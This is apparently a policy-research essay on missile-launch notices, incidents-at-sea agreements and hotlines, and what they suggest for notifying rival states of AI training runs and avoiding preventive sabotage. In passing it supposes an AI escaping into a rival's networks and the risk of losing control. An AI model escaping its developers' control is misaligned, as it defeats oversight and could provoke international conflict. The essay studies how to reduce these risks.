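For the first few minutes of flight, a test missile can look the same on radar as the start of a nuclear attack, and a government may have only those minutes to decide how to respond. If the other side gave notice the day before, the radar crew can compare the missile's track with what was announced.

The first version, the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, covered only launches that would leave a country's territory in the direction of the other party. According to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, each government also had to notify the other immediately if unidentified objects on its warning systems, or an unexplained nuclear incident, created a risk of war. The incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 added public warnings to ships and aircraft, but these only had to mark a danger zone and did not have to mention a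 missile.

A third agreement closed most of the gaps in 1988. Negotiators had already drafted rules on launch notices for START, a strategic arms treaty that was still years from completion. In May 1988 the United States proposed a separate agreement on notices, and the two foreign ministers signed it the same month. An archived U.S. State Department page gives the agreement's text and history.

Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile launch from land or submarine, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice is valid for four days, and the sender doesn't have to report a delay within that period or a cancellation. Either country can leave the agreement on 12 months' notice.

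The drafters also limited what a notice reveals. For a submarine launch, the sender need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so the rival does not learn where the submarine is. The sender decides how large an impact area to announce.

A rival can believe such a notice because it can check the launch against it. One missile rising from the announced area toward the announced impact zone fits the notice, while a missile heading elsewhere, or thirty missiles, would not. An attacker would also lose surprise by announcing a date. Suppose that one in a hundred launches that worry a radar crew is an attack, that governments announce 98 percent of their tests, and that attackers announce only 2 percent of their attacks. The chance that a launch is an attack is then about 1 in 4,900 if it was announced and one in three if it was not. Notices reassure the crew about most launches, but they make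 an unannounced one far more alarming than it would be if nobody sent notices.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

A lost notice caused a false alarm in Russia on 25 January 1995. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), scientists at Norway's Andøya range had launched 607 research rockets since 1962 and routinely warned neighboring countries beforehand. On 21 December 1994 they asked the Norwegian Foreign Ministry to announce another launch, planned for between 15 January and 10 February, to study the northern lights. The new rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger than its predecessors and about the size of the Trident II, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile.

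The notice never reached the Russian radar crews. According to the museum, it did not reach Russian officials at all. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the Russian Foreign Ministry received it and that, for reasons still unknown, it did not reach the Defense Ministry.

The crew on duty saw what could have been a missile from an American submarine. Some Russian officers feared that an attack might begin with a single warhead exploding high above Russia to blind its radars. The crew had no time to ask superiors for advice and reported the launch to Moscow, as it had practiced in drills. Within minutes, observers established that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometers, according to EUCOM, the US military's European command, and came down near Spitsbergen in the Arctic. The next day President Boris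 Yeltsin announced that he had for the first time used his "nuclear briefcase", which linked him to his military commanders.

Experts disagree about how dangerous the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident was. In accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", while Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rates the danger at three out of ten. Podvig says the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the nuclear briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. The Kremlin had a motive to dramatize the event because its war in Chechnya had made Russia look weak. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that officials have never disclosed the details. The case is therefore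 better evidence that a misplaced notice can cause a false alarm than that the alarm nearly caused a war.

Norway launched a similar rocket four years later, again after notifying Russia. The Russian missile force announced that it had detected the rocket and that it posed no threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *NORWEGIAN MISSILE LAUNCH A "ROUTINE" EVENT THIS TIME* credits better communication between the Russian foreign and defense ministries. The two launches are the closest thing to a controlled comparison between a notice that arrived and one that did not. But the Russians also remembered the first rocket, and Jamestown suggests that their computers had become better at identifying missiles. They might therefore have stayed calm in 1999 even without the notice.

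### The centers that carry the messages

Since 1987 Washington and Moscow have had offices for missile-launch notifications, called the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In 1983 US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had backed a more ambitious plan, in which the centers would also discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role, and the centers became a channel for notices that other agreements require, separate from the leaders' hotline.

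The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defense Ministry. The American staff work around the clock. They translate each incoming message, pass it to the agencies that need it, and test the line every two hours. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think Norway's notice would have reached the right people if it had gone through the Russian center. That is likely, since the message went missing on its way to the ministry that houses the center.

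The US center exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, the center sent 1,182 notices under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, and received 891. The published counts do not list notices under the 1988 launch agreement separately, so they do not show how many tests the two sides announced under it. Gottemoeller, who was the chief US negotiator of New START, and Zhukov strongly support the centers, but they acknowledge that message counts do not measure risk and that little public evidence connects the centers to the absence of accidental escalation.

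The best example is a message sent outside any treaty. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert level while the Pentagon's link to Moscow was down. The deputy secretary of state used the center to tell Russia that the alert was a response to the emergency and was "not directed at Russia". Radar could not have confirmed this reassurance about US intentions, but the attacks on New York and Washington were visible to everyone and gave Moscow a good reason to believe it.

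### How well other governments give notice

Other states have adopted their own versions of the launch agreement. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Hawaii-based research institute Pacific Forum, compares the terms and record of each.

| Agreement | What states announce | Minimum notice | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1988 | All launches of long-range missiles from land or submarine | 24 hours | Shorter-range missiles |
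| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missile and space launches | None stated | Voluntary; China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 72 hours before a five-day launch window | Cruise missiles; launches from submerged submarines |
| Russia–China, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with ranges above 2,000 km, fired in listed directions; space launches | 24 hours | Each side may skip two launches a year |

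Compliance has been best where two governments worry about each other's missiles. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the 1988 US-Soviet agreement. The Hague Code, which about 150 states have joined, has a weaker record. Russia sent notices under it from 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. The United States began sending notices in 2010, and The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reported that these would cover most but not all of its long-range missile tests. The code cannot be enforced, and its members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who complies.

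India and Pakistan have agreed to notify each other of missile tests, but each has complained that the other failed to announce some launches. The agreement would not have covered the cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. It also allows several launches in the same window, which could let an attacker disguise a strike as a test. To reduce that danger, it bans test flights within 40 kilometers of the border and impacts within 75 kilometers of it.

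Russia sought its notification agreement with China because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles flew toward Russian territory. China has avoided a similar agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that American intelligence would learn from the notices when to watch and that Chinese missiles do not normally fly east.

On 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980, and said it had notified "relevant countries" beforehand. Reports named the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. Alberque and colleagues think China was more open than usual because such launches are rare and its neighbors were likely to react. They want the United States to use the episode to seek a formal agreement. So far, the launch shows only that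 China will give notice when staying silent would be risky for China itself.

### What broke down and what lasted

The most ambitious plan was a joint warning center in Moscow, where Americans and Russians would share radar and satellite data on launches as they happened. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to the idea in 1998, and a memorandum followed in June 2000. Its text, in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe*, cites the need "to minimize the consequences of a false missile attack warning". Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians would have run the center day and night. In a case like the Norwegian rocket, Russian officers could have checked their radar against American data.

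The center never opened. The two governments first argued over whether Americans working on it should pay Russian taxes and be liable for damages. A 2006 settlement for another project offered a way to resolve that dispute, but by then the United States planned to place ten missile interceptors in Poland. *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*, a 2007 article in Arms Control Today, reported Russian officials as saying that Russia would not want to reveal technical information about its warning systems while the United States was deploying such weapons. Talks continued under President Obama with little progress, and the governments gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

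Telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight about its speed, stages and guidance, reveals how well the weapon performs, which a launch notice does not. In June 2023, after Russia had suspended New START, the United States stopped sharing telemetry and the locations of its missiles and launchers, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). Both countries kept sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

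New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on the two countries' deployed strategic weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The 1988 agreement does not depend on New START and remains in force. Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides still comply, because neither has accused the other of stopping. This evidence is indirect, but each government would notice an unannounced test and have a reason to complain.

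Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements about a real danger last, while broad and intrusive ones usually fail. The sample is small, and the joint center might have opened if the two sides had not quarreled over missile defense. Still, the failed exchanges were the ones that revealed the most about each side's capabilities.

Two episodes from the war in Ukraine show the limits of launch notices. In November 2024, Russia notified the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice helped Washington see that the missile was not an attack on the United States, but it did not protect Dnipro. In 2022, after President Putin placed his nuclear forces on special alert at the start of the invasion, the United States postponed a missile test, apparently because it judged that the usual notice would not be reassuring enough.

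### Where the comparison with training runs fails

A government that detects a missile fears that it is under attack, and an accurate notice of a test can remove that fear. Accurate notice of an AI training run may not reassure a rival government even if the run is harmless, and if the run is dangerous, the notice confirms the rival's fear, as the strike example showed.

A missile-launch notice is informative because testers send one and attackers rarely do. A harmless AI training run is harder to recognize from a notice, because a company training a commercial model and a government seeking dominance could send almost identical ones, with the same site, start date and amount of compute. Suppose one large run in five is dangerous, and builders announce 98 percent of harmless runs and 98 percent of dangerous ones. A rival that receives a notice should still think the chance of danger is one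 in five. To lower that estimate, the notice would have to include something that the rival could check and that the builder of a dangerous model could not truthfully claim.

Radar lets a government check a launch within minutes. Outside observers cannot see the purpose of a training run, so verifying a notice about one would require inspections or some other access to the site. The joint warning center failed partly because Russia did not want to reveal how its systems worked.

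A missile's flight is too short for talks, so the right officials must have the notice before launch, but a training run lasts long enough for a rival that receives no notice to ask what is going on. Advance notice gives the rival more time for questions, but also more time to prepare sabotage. China's worry that launch notices would help American intelligence would be much stronger for training runs. A data center stays in one place and has to keep running, whereas a missile has left its launch site before anyone can act on the radar track, and the 1988 agreement conceals the positions of submarines. A saboteur could also use a start date to time an attack for the most damage.

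For decades the two superpowers announced tests of missiles that could destroy each other's cities, and neither bombed the other's test ranges. Supporters of notification for AI projects could cite this as a precedent. But both superpowers could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and neither expected one successful test to give its rival permanent dominance. Their restraint doesn't show what a government would do if it believed that a single training run by a rival could end its ability to defend itself.

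A notice of a training run that described the model's expected abilities would be more like missile telemetry than a launch notice, because it would reveal how far the project had progressed. If the American decision in 2023 to stop giving Russia telemetry is a guide, governments would quickly cut off such notices when relations worsened, which is when a rival would need them most.

### What an AI notice system could borrow

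The practical arrangements for launch notices transfer to AI better than the reassurance the notices provide. Officials can send a notice without asking senior leaders for approval each time because the two sides agreed on its format and contents in advance. That would be especially useful with China, where the Communist Party closely controls contacts with the United States. A fixed format would also make it obvious if a government left out the size or length of a training run.

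The messages would need a staffed office at each end. The U.S. State Department's page *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*, from about 2012, lists Russian, French, German, Spanish and Italian as the languages the center's officers translated. An AI center would need people who read Chinese and understand computing. It would also need a tested way to reach the officials who advise on sabotage or military action, since the Norwegian notice got lost somewhere between the foreign ministry and the radar crews.

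Frequent notices of ordinary runs would keep the system working and make each notice less alarming. Governments would then have to make sure companies reported reliably, because a missing notice looks more suspicious once notices are routine. A precise start date would also help, because it would make it easier for a rival to match the notice with what it observes. Norway's notice gave a 26-day launch window, compared with four days under the 1988 agreement.

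Negotiators would find it hard to decide whether to combine notices with limits. The 1988 agreement outlasted New START because it was separate, which is a reason to keep notices of training runs apart from any treaty that restricts them. But a separate agreement would have no agreed conditions for a pause, and without those a notice could provoke a strike.

Records from American and Russian warning centers could show how often crews used a notice to dismiss an alarm, and whether they would have dismissed it anyway. But governments have little reason to release these records, which would reveal little about preventive strikes. Crisis exercises could test more directly how notification affects decisions about such strikes. Organizers could give some teams of officials notice of a rival's training run, give others notice plus an inspection report, and tell the rest nothing, then compare how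 often each group chose sabotage. They would also have to vary how suspicious the teams were at the start.

The United States and China could also exchange sample notices for training runs that have already finished. Analysts in each country would try to judge from the notices alone which runs had produced ordinary commercial models and which had served military or automated research projects. If the analysts did no better than chance, both governments would learn that notices without inspections are not enough to make the distinction that matters most to them.

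## How incidents-at-sea rules and hotlines have worked in crises

Unlike launch notices, which governments send before anything has gone wrong, rules of conduct and hotlines have to work when rival forces are already close together and their governments are barely speaking. The American and Soviet navies kept such an arrangement going through the worst years of the late Cold War. The United States and China have copied most of its text, but with much poorer results, largely because they disagree about whether American forces should be near China's coast at all.

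### What the two navies agreed

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other with close passes, deliberate bumping and mock attacks. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, says that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several low passes near the carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the plane. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says naval staffs finished the work in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. The Incidents at Sea Agreement took effect on signing, in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

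According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Incidents at Sea Agreement requires ships to keep clear of the other side's formations, and a ship that is spying on another must stay far enough away not to endanger it. Crews may not shine lights on the other side's bridge or launch objects toward its ships, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. When ships maneuver near each other, their crews use agreed signals to show what they intend to do. A protocol added in 1973 bans mock attacks on nonmilitary ships.

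The ban on simulated attacks matters most in a crisis. According to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), it covers aiming guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes. A captain who sees a launcher turn toward the ship may have seconds to judge whether its crew is practicing or about to fire, and the two look the same.

The incidents-at-sea rules are vague about distance. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed limits on how close ships and aircraft could come, but the United States insisted on general standards of conduct, according to Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. The vague rules worked tolerably well because the navies had regular ways to discuss individual cases. They sent complaints through naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, and their delegations met every year to review the incidents. Hendrycks and Khoja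 hope that regular talks could clarify vague red lines for AI in the same way. The navies had an easier task, because crews on both sides had seen the encounters under discussion.

*Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), by the historian David Winkler, describes the first review, held in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his American delegation to show no interest in Soviet secrets and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. When an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel told the Soviet admiral leading the delegation that the Americans were still searching it, and the admiral praised Weinel's honesty for the rest of the visit.

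Smith notes that the agreement left out encounters between submarines because the United States insisted. The two navies therefore accepted rules for visible encounters but had none for some of their most secret operations.

### Whether the agreement reduced incidents

Incidents are usually said to have fallen from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes these figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. Winkler's lists give much lower numbers. According to Bogart's review of Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, they contain some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents since then, including those with China. The book ends in 2016, so the average is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it.

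These sources must be counting different things, since 100 incidents a year would add up to Winkler's entire pre-1972 list in two and a half years. The agreement also created a formal channel for complaints, which probably led the two sides to record minor episodes that nobody would have listed before. Neither set of figures shows how often the two sides' ships and aircraft met, so a fall in incidents could mean safer encounters or fewer of them.

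Other changes could explain part of any decline. The deadliest period was over well before 1972. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) quotes Winkler's estimate that air clashes between 1945 and 1960 killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators. McKinney (2019), in another review of *Incidents at Sea*, points out that satellites then took over much of the spying that had required flights. The early 1970s were also years of détente, and the American fleet was shrinking as the Vietnam War wound down. International rules for preventing collisions, which Washington and Moscow helped negotiate at the same time, came into force in 1977.

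Better evidence comes from cases where a particular kind of harassment stopped after a complaint. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled the American message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and the Soviets stopped. Earlier that year, Navy Secretary John Lehman had said that the Soviets stopped other practices after Americans raised them at the annual review, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports both men's accounts.

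Détente cannot explain that restraint, because it had ended by 1983. However, the evidence is mostly American. McKinney complains that Winkler interviewed almost every important American but used virtually no Russian sources, so it is unclear how often Soviet officers thought the Americans were at fault.

### The Mediterranean in 1973

The Incidents at Sea Agreement was less than seventeen months old when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. The superpowers backed opposite sides and sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean. Bouchard's dissertation *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (1988), which draws on interviews with and letters from American commanders, found no collisions among these ships. American carrier groups used the agreed signals, and Soviet ships stayed out of their formations, unlike in the 1967 war, when they had harassed the American fleet at close quarters.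 Soviet crews still broke some of the rules by aiming weapons at American ships, firing flares at aircraft and using searchlights at night.

Even so, the fleets came close to a battle. The White House kept the American carriers in small, fixed areas so that their movements would not send Moscow the wrong signal. This made them easy targets for Soviet ships with anti-ship missiles. American commanders responded by having ships and aircraft constantly target the Soviet ships, ready to destroy them if they prepared to fire. Both navies believed that whoever fired first might win. On 26 October the Soviets began rehearsing an attack using the actual American carriers as targets, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on simulated attacks.

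Secretary of State Henry Kissinger later wrote that the fleets had been "milling around". Bouchard concludes that Kissinger and President Nixon were probably unaware of what the ships were doing to each other. Goldstein and Zhukov used newly available Russian sources in *A Tale of Two Fleets* and found that the standoff was more dangerous than most people had realized.

Bouchard says nobody fired because neither government wanted a war, the two communicated often, and the American commanders were careful. He does not list the agreement as a reason, though Pedrozo gives it part of the credit. The rules probably prevented some of the collisions and close passes that could have started a fight. They did not reduce the advantage of shooting first, which Fearon illustrates with his two gunslingers.

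A dispute over an AI project could turn out worse than the 1973 crisis even if both sides obeyed similar rules. The danger in 1973 came from nervous commanders whose leaders wanted to avoid a fight, but in a preventive strike the leaders would be choosing to attack.

### What happened when relations collapsed

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 put the annual reviews at risk. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet forces of violating the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then claim the United States had breached the agreement. He also argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations.

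The Americans went to Moscow but skipped the lavish outings. Winkler reports that their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. According to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at Sea*, the meetings continued through the 1980s, when the two militaries had no other direct contact. The longest interruption in those years was a six-month delay in 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

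The Soviet navy had its own reasons to protect the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the navy valued dealing directly with the US Navy because this set it apart from the other Soviet services. Canceling the talks would have lowered its prestige at home.

In February 1988 two American warships sailed close to Crimea to assert a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters, and two Soviet warships rammed them. The agreement applied only on the high seas, so it did not settle who was in the right, but it gave the navies a place to discuss the collision. At that summer's review a Soviet admiral called the American operations "unnecessarily provocative". McKinney reports that his American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. Mustin would have found it much harder to concede the point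 in public. In 1989 the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of passage, and the United States acknowledged that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right there.

Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) shows that American and Russian officers were still holding reviews in May 2021. Despite regular meetings, Russian attack aircraft made low passes over American destroyers in the Baltic and Black Seas in 2016 and 2017.

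### The weaker record with China

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which Godek and Elmgren use as their model for an AI dialogue, in January 1998. It provided for annual safety talks but had no system of signals. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. The two militaries did not hold a special meeting about the collision under the 1998 agreement until September.

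Later documents filled most of the gaps, giving China and the United States nearly everything on paper that the Soviet and American navies had. In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies meeting in Qingdao, China, reaffirmed a code of signals for unplanned encounters. That November, the American and Chinese defense ministers signed a memorandum on safe conduct that borrowed the Soviet agreement's language on aiming weapons. A section on encounters between aircraft followed in 2015.

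An article for the U.S. Naval Institute suggests why the agreements with China have worked less well than the Soviet one. During the Cold War, the U.S. and Soviet navies kept their complaints confidential, and one Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. Today each side tends to publish video of the other's misbehavior, which makes such an admission unlikely. The Soviet agreement also bound the two governments, whereas the Chinese ones are between defense ministries, and China's leaders have repeatedly ordered their ministry to break off contact.

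Pedrozo adds that non-naval vessels often caused the trouble. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag a cable towed by the American surveillance ship Impeccable, then stopped in front of the ship. An agreement between the two navies would not have covered these vessels.

Signals and reviews can prevent misunderstandings, but they are of little use when one side creates the danger on purpose. China regards American surveillance flights near its coast as a threat, while the United States regards them as lawful. If rules made the flights safer, China might expect more of them. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then nominated to lead American forces in the Pacific, said he believed Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive, in the hope that the Americans would leave.

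Pedrozo opposed an American-Chinese version of the 1972 agreement partly because it would raise the Chinese navy's standing. Yet such prestige seems to have been one of the main reasons the Soviet navy complied with the original.

China has also protested by refusing or canceling contact. Elmgren and Koh report that American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and again after the 2001 collision. In August 2022 China canceled several military dialogues, including the maritime safety talks, because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon on 4 February 2023, China refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. President Xi agreed to reopen the military channels that November.

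### What hotlines have done

Washington and Moscow set up their direct link in 1963 because messages had traveled dangerously slowly during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. American officials took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The original link was a teleprinter. Because it carried text rather than speech, both leaders had time to think before replying, and each could write in his own language, which reduced the risk of mistranslation.

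Most accounts date the first use of the Washington-Moscow hotline in a crisis to 1967, but Bouchard describes an earlier message. In August 1964, after North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Khrushchev he hoped there would be no more attacks. Within days, after reports of a second attack, the United States bombed North Vietnam.

President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages over the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake, and American aircraft headed toward it. Johnson told Kosygin that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet forces nearby could watch where the planes went, so Moscow had some way to check this. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten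 military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer.

In the 1973 war, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline on 23 October to discuss a failing ceasefire. The following night, the Soviet ambassador passed on the most alarming message, that Soviet troops might go to Egypt without the Americans. Washington raised the alert level of its forces worldwide before finishing its reply. Bouchard nevertheless thinks the crisis would have been worse without direct communication, because each side would have had to guess what the other's military moves meant.

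A hotline does not help if the side that made the mistake does not use it. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which came down more than 100 kilometers inside Pakistan without killing anyone. The two armies' heads of operations had long had a hotline, but according to press reports India did not use it. Pakistan's military announced the incident the next day, and India acknowledged it publicly only on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction. Pakistan complained that it should have been told at once.

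India may have needed time to find out what had happened, and it was embarrassed. A government whose AI had escaped into a rival's networks would face much the same difficulties. India and Pakistan did use the hotline in May 2025 to arrange a ceasefire after four days of fighting, but by then both wanted to stop and neither had to admit a mistake.

Histories of individual hotlines are common, but no study seems to have tested across many crises whether hotlines reduce escalation. Simply comparing countries with and without them would mislead. Governments install hotlines with the rivals they are most likely to fight, so countries that have them may well have more dangerous crises. Governments also choose when to answer, and one that picks up may already want to calm things down. A better study would follow the same pairs of rivals before and after they got a hotline, and would count unanswered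 calls as well as famous conversations.

### How AI projects differ from ships

Officers in both navies had a strong personal interest in the rules because reckless maneuvers near another warship could sink their own ship and kill them. Someone sabotaging a data center from another country runs little risk of physical harm. The closest AI equivalent to the danger at sea is loss of control, which is one reason the 2026 incident channel is easier to justify than rules on sabotage.

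Most of the leading projects also belong to private companies. Like the cargo ships of 2009, these companies could cause an incident without being party to any agreement between armed forces, and their governments may have less control over them than China had over those ships. The 1973 protocol offers a partial solution because it protected nonmilitary vessels without requiring their owners to sign anything. The United States and China could similarly promise that their cyber forces would not rehearse attacks on commercial data centers.

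Rival states would have to decide which intrusions count as rehearsals for an attack. An intruder who enters a data center's cooling controls only to look around gains much of the access needed to wreck it. Engineers who discover the intrusion can't tell whether an attack will follow, like a captain watching a missile launcher turn toward his ship. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prevent their forces from interfering with each other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment (United Nations, 1990). A similar promise could cover the power and cooling systems of declared sites.

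Limits on hacking AI projects would be much harder to enforce than rules at sea. Warships fly flags and their crews can photograph violations, but hackers conceal who sent them, and a government that complains may reveal how it caught them. States may also refuse to give up their access to rivals' systems. MAIM depends on states being able to sabotage rivals' projects, so a government that accepted it would want its cyber forces left out of the agreement, as the Americans wanted submarines left out in 1972.

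An AI agreement of this kind would have to stay narrow in subject. Alberque and colleagues reached the same conclusion about launch notices, and the naval record supports it. Whether a rival may build a superintelligence at all is a much broader question. It resembles the dispute over whether American ships belong near China's coast, which more than two decades of safety talks have not settled.

The United States and China could still adopt the confidential annual review from the incidents-at-sea agreement to discuss AI accidents and intrusions, and each embassy could have a technical attaché to receive complaints between meetings. But no agency in Washington or Beijing yet has a stake in the AI dialogue comparable to the Soviet navy's stake in keeping its meetings on schedule.

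## Would notice of a training run come early enough?

The American and Soviet navies could leave most complaints until the next annual review because neither risked losing its fleet in the meantime. A government that fears a training run has a deadline, and if a warning arrives too late for it to check the facts, talk to the builder and still act, it will be tempted to skip the talks. On current figures, notice of a large conventional run would usually come early enough. The harder cases are an undeclared run and an intelligence recursion, which might need no new data center and have no clear starting date.

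### Counting the days

Decision time runs from the moment a government has credible knowledge of a training run to the moment when action stops helping. Usable time is what remains after subtracting the time the government needs to check what it has heard and decide. The worried state can accept a consultation period only if the period is shorter than its usable time.

The table shows three invented cases. In each, checking takes 20 days, the consultation period lasts 30 days, and action stops helping when the run or the recursion ends.

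| Case | Rival learns of it | Days until the end | Usable time | After consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-day run, announced | 30 days before the start | 130 | 110 days | 80 days left |
| 100-day run, undeclared | Day 70 | 30 | 10 days | 20 days short |
| 42-day recursion on existing chips | Day 21 | 21 | 1 day | 29 days short |

Receiving any notice of a run helps a rival more than having that notice a month ahead. If the builder announced the first run only 24 hours in advance, as with missile tests, the rival would still have 51 days left after the talks. Faster checking would give the rival more time in the other two cases, the undeclared run and the recursion. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows five days for an explanation, and 24 hours for access once its council approves an inspection. If the council approved immediately, checking might take six days. The rival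 would then have 24 days of usable time for the undeclared run and 15 for the recursion, both still less than the consultation period.

The end of a run is also too late a deadline for notice, because a government may feel pressure to act well before then. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and Abecassis points out in his essay for MIRI that they can return to the last good copy after sabotage. Suppose a strike destroys the data center, but a saved copy survives and the builder has another cluster a tenth as powerful. Finishing the model there would take 800 days after a strike on day 20 of a 100-day run, but 100 days after a strike on day 90. A government that waits until late in the run therefore gains much less delay for the same risk of war.

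A rival notified of a run may also not learn that the run is dangerous until someone tests the half-trained model. If worrying results first appear on day 60 of the announced run, and the rival hears of them that day, it has 20 days of usable time. That is too little for the consultation period, even though the original notice came a month early. Builders would therefore have to send updates during training.

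### How long frontier runs last

A 100-day run is realistic. An Epoch AI researcher, commenting on *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, wrote that large runs often took up to 90 days and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Epoch has since estimated that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If that trend has held, the longest runs now last well over 100 days.

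Training runs should stop getting longer at about nine months, for economic reasons. A developer with a fixed release date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a compound rate of *g* a year, the best run length is 1/*g* years. Epoch estimates that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3, and hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the longest sensible run about 8.6 months. Epoch expects frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027.

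Longer runs give rivals more time. If the builder announced an 8.6-month run 30 days ahead, its rival would have about 240 days left after checking and talks. Even if the builder didn't declare the run and the rival found it 70 percent of the way through, the rival would have 58 usable days, enough for the consultation period.

The same formula implies that if AI made algorithmic research ten times as fast, the longest sensible run would shrink to about 32 days, because a model trained for longer would be obsolete before it was finished. With 30 days' notice, a rival would then have only 12 days left after checking and talks.

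Larger data centers can shorten training runs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will have a theoretical speed of 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, the Abilene site could repeat that run in about a week. Developers have mostly used extra chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner, but a government that expected sabotage might prefer a shorter run.

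A fixed lead time would work for some training runs but not others. If a rival needs 20 days for checking and 30 for talks, it must receive the notice at least 50 days before the run ends. The builder could send the notice on the day training starts for a 100-day run, but would have to send it at least 43 days before the start of a seven-day run. Negotiators could base the lead time on the run's expected length, which the notice would have to state anyway.

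### How fast a recursion could go

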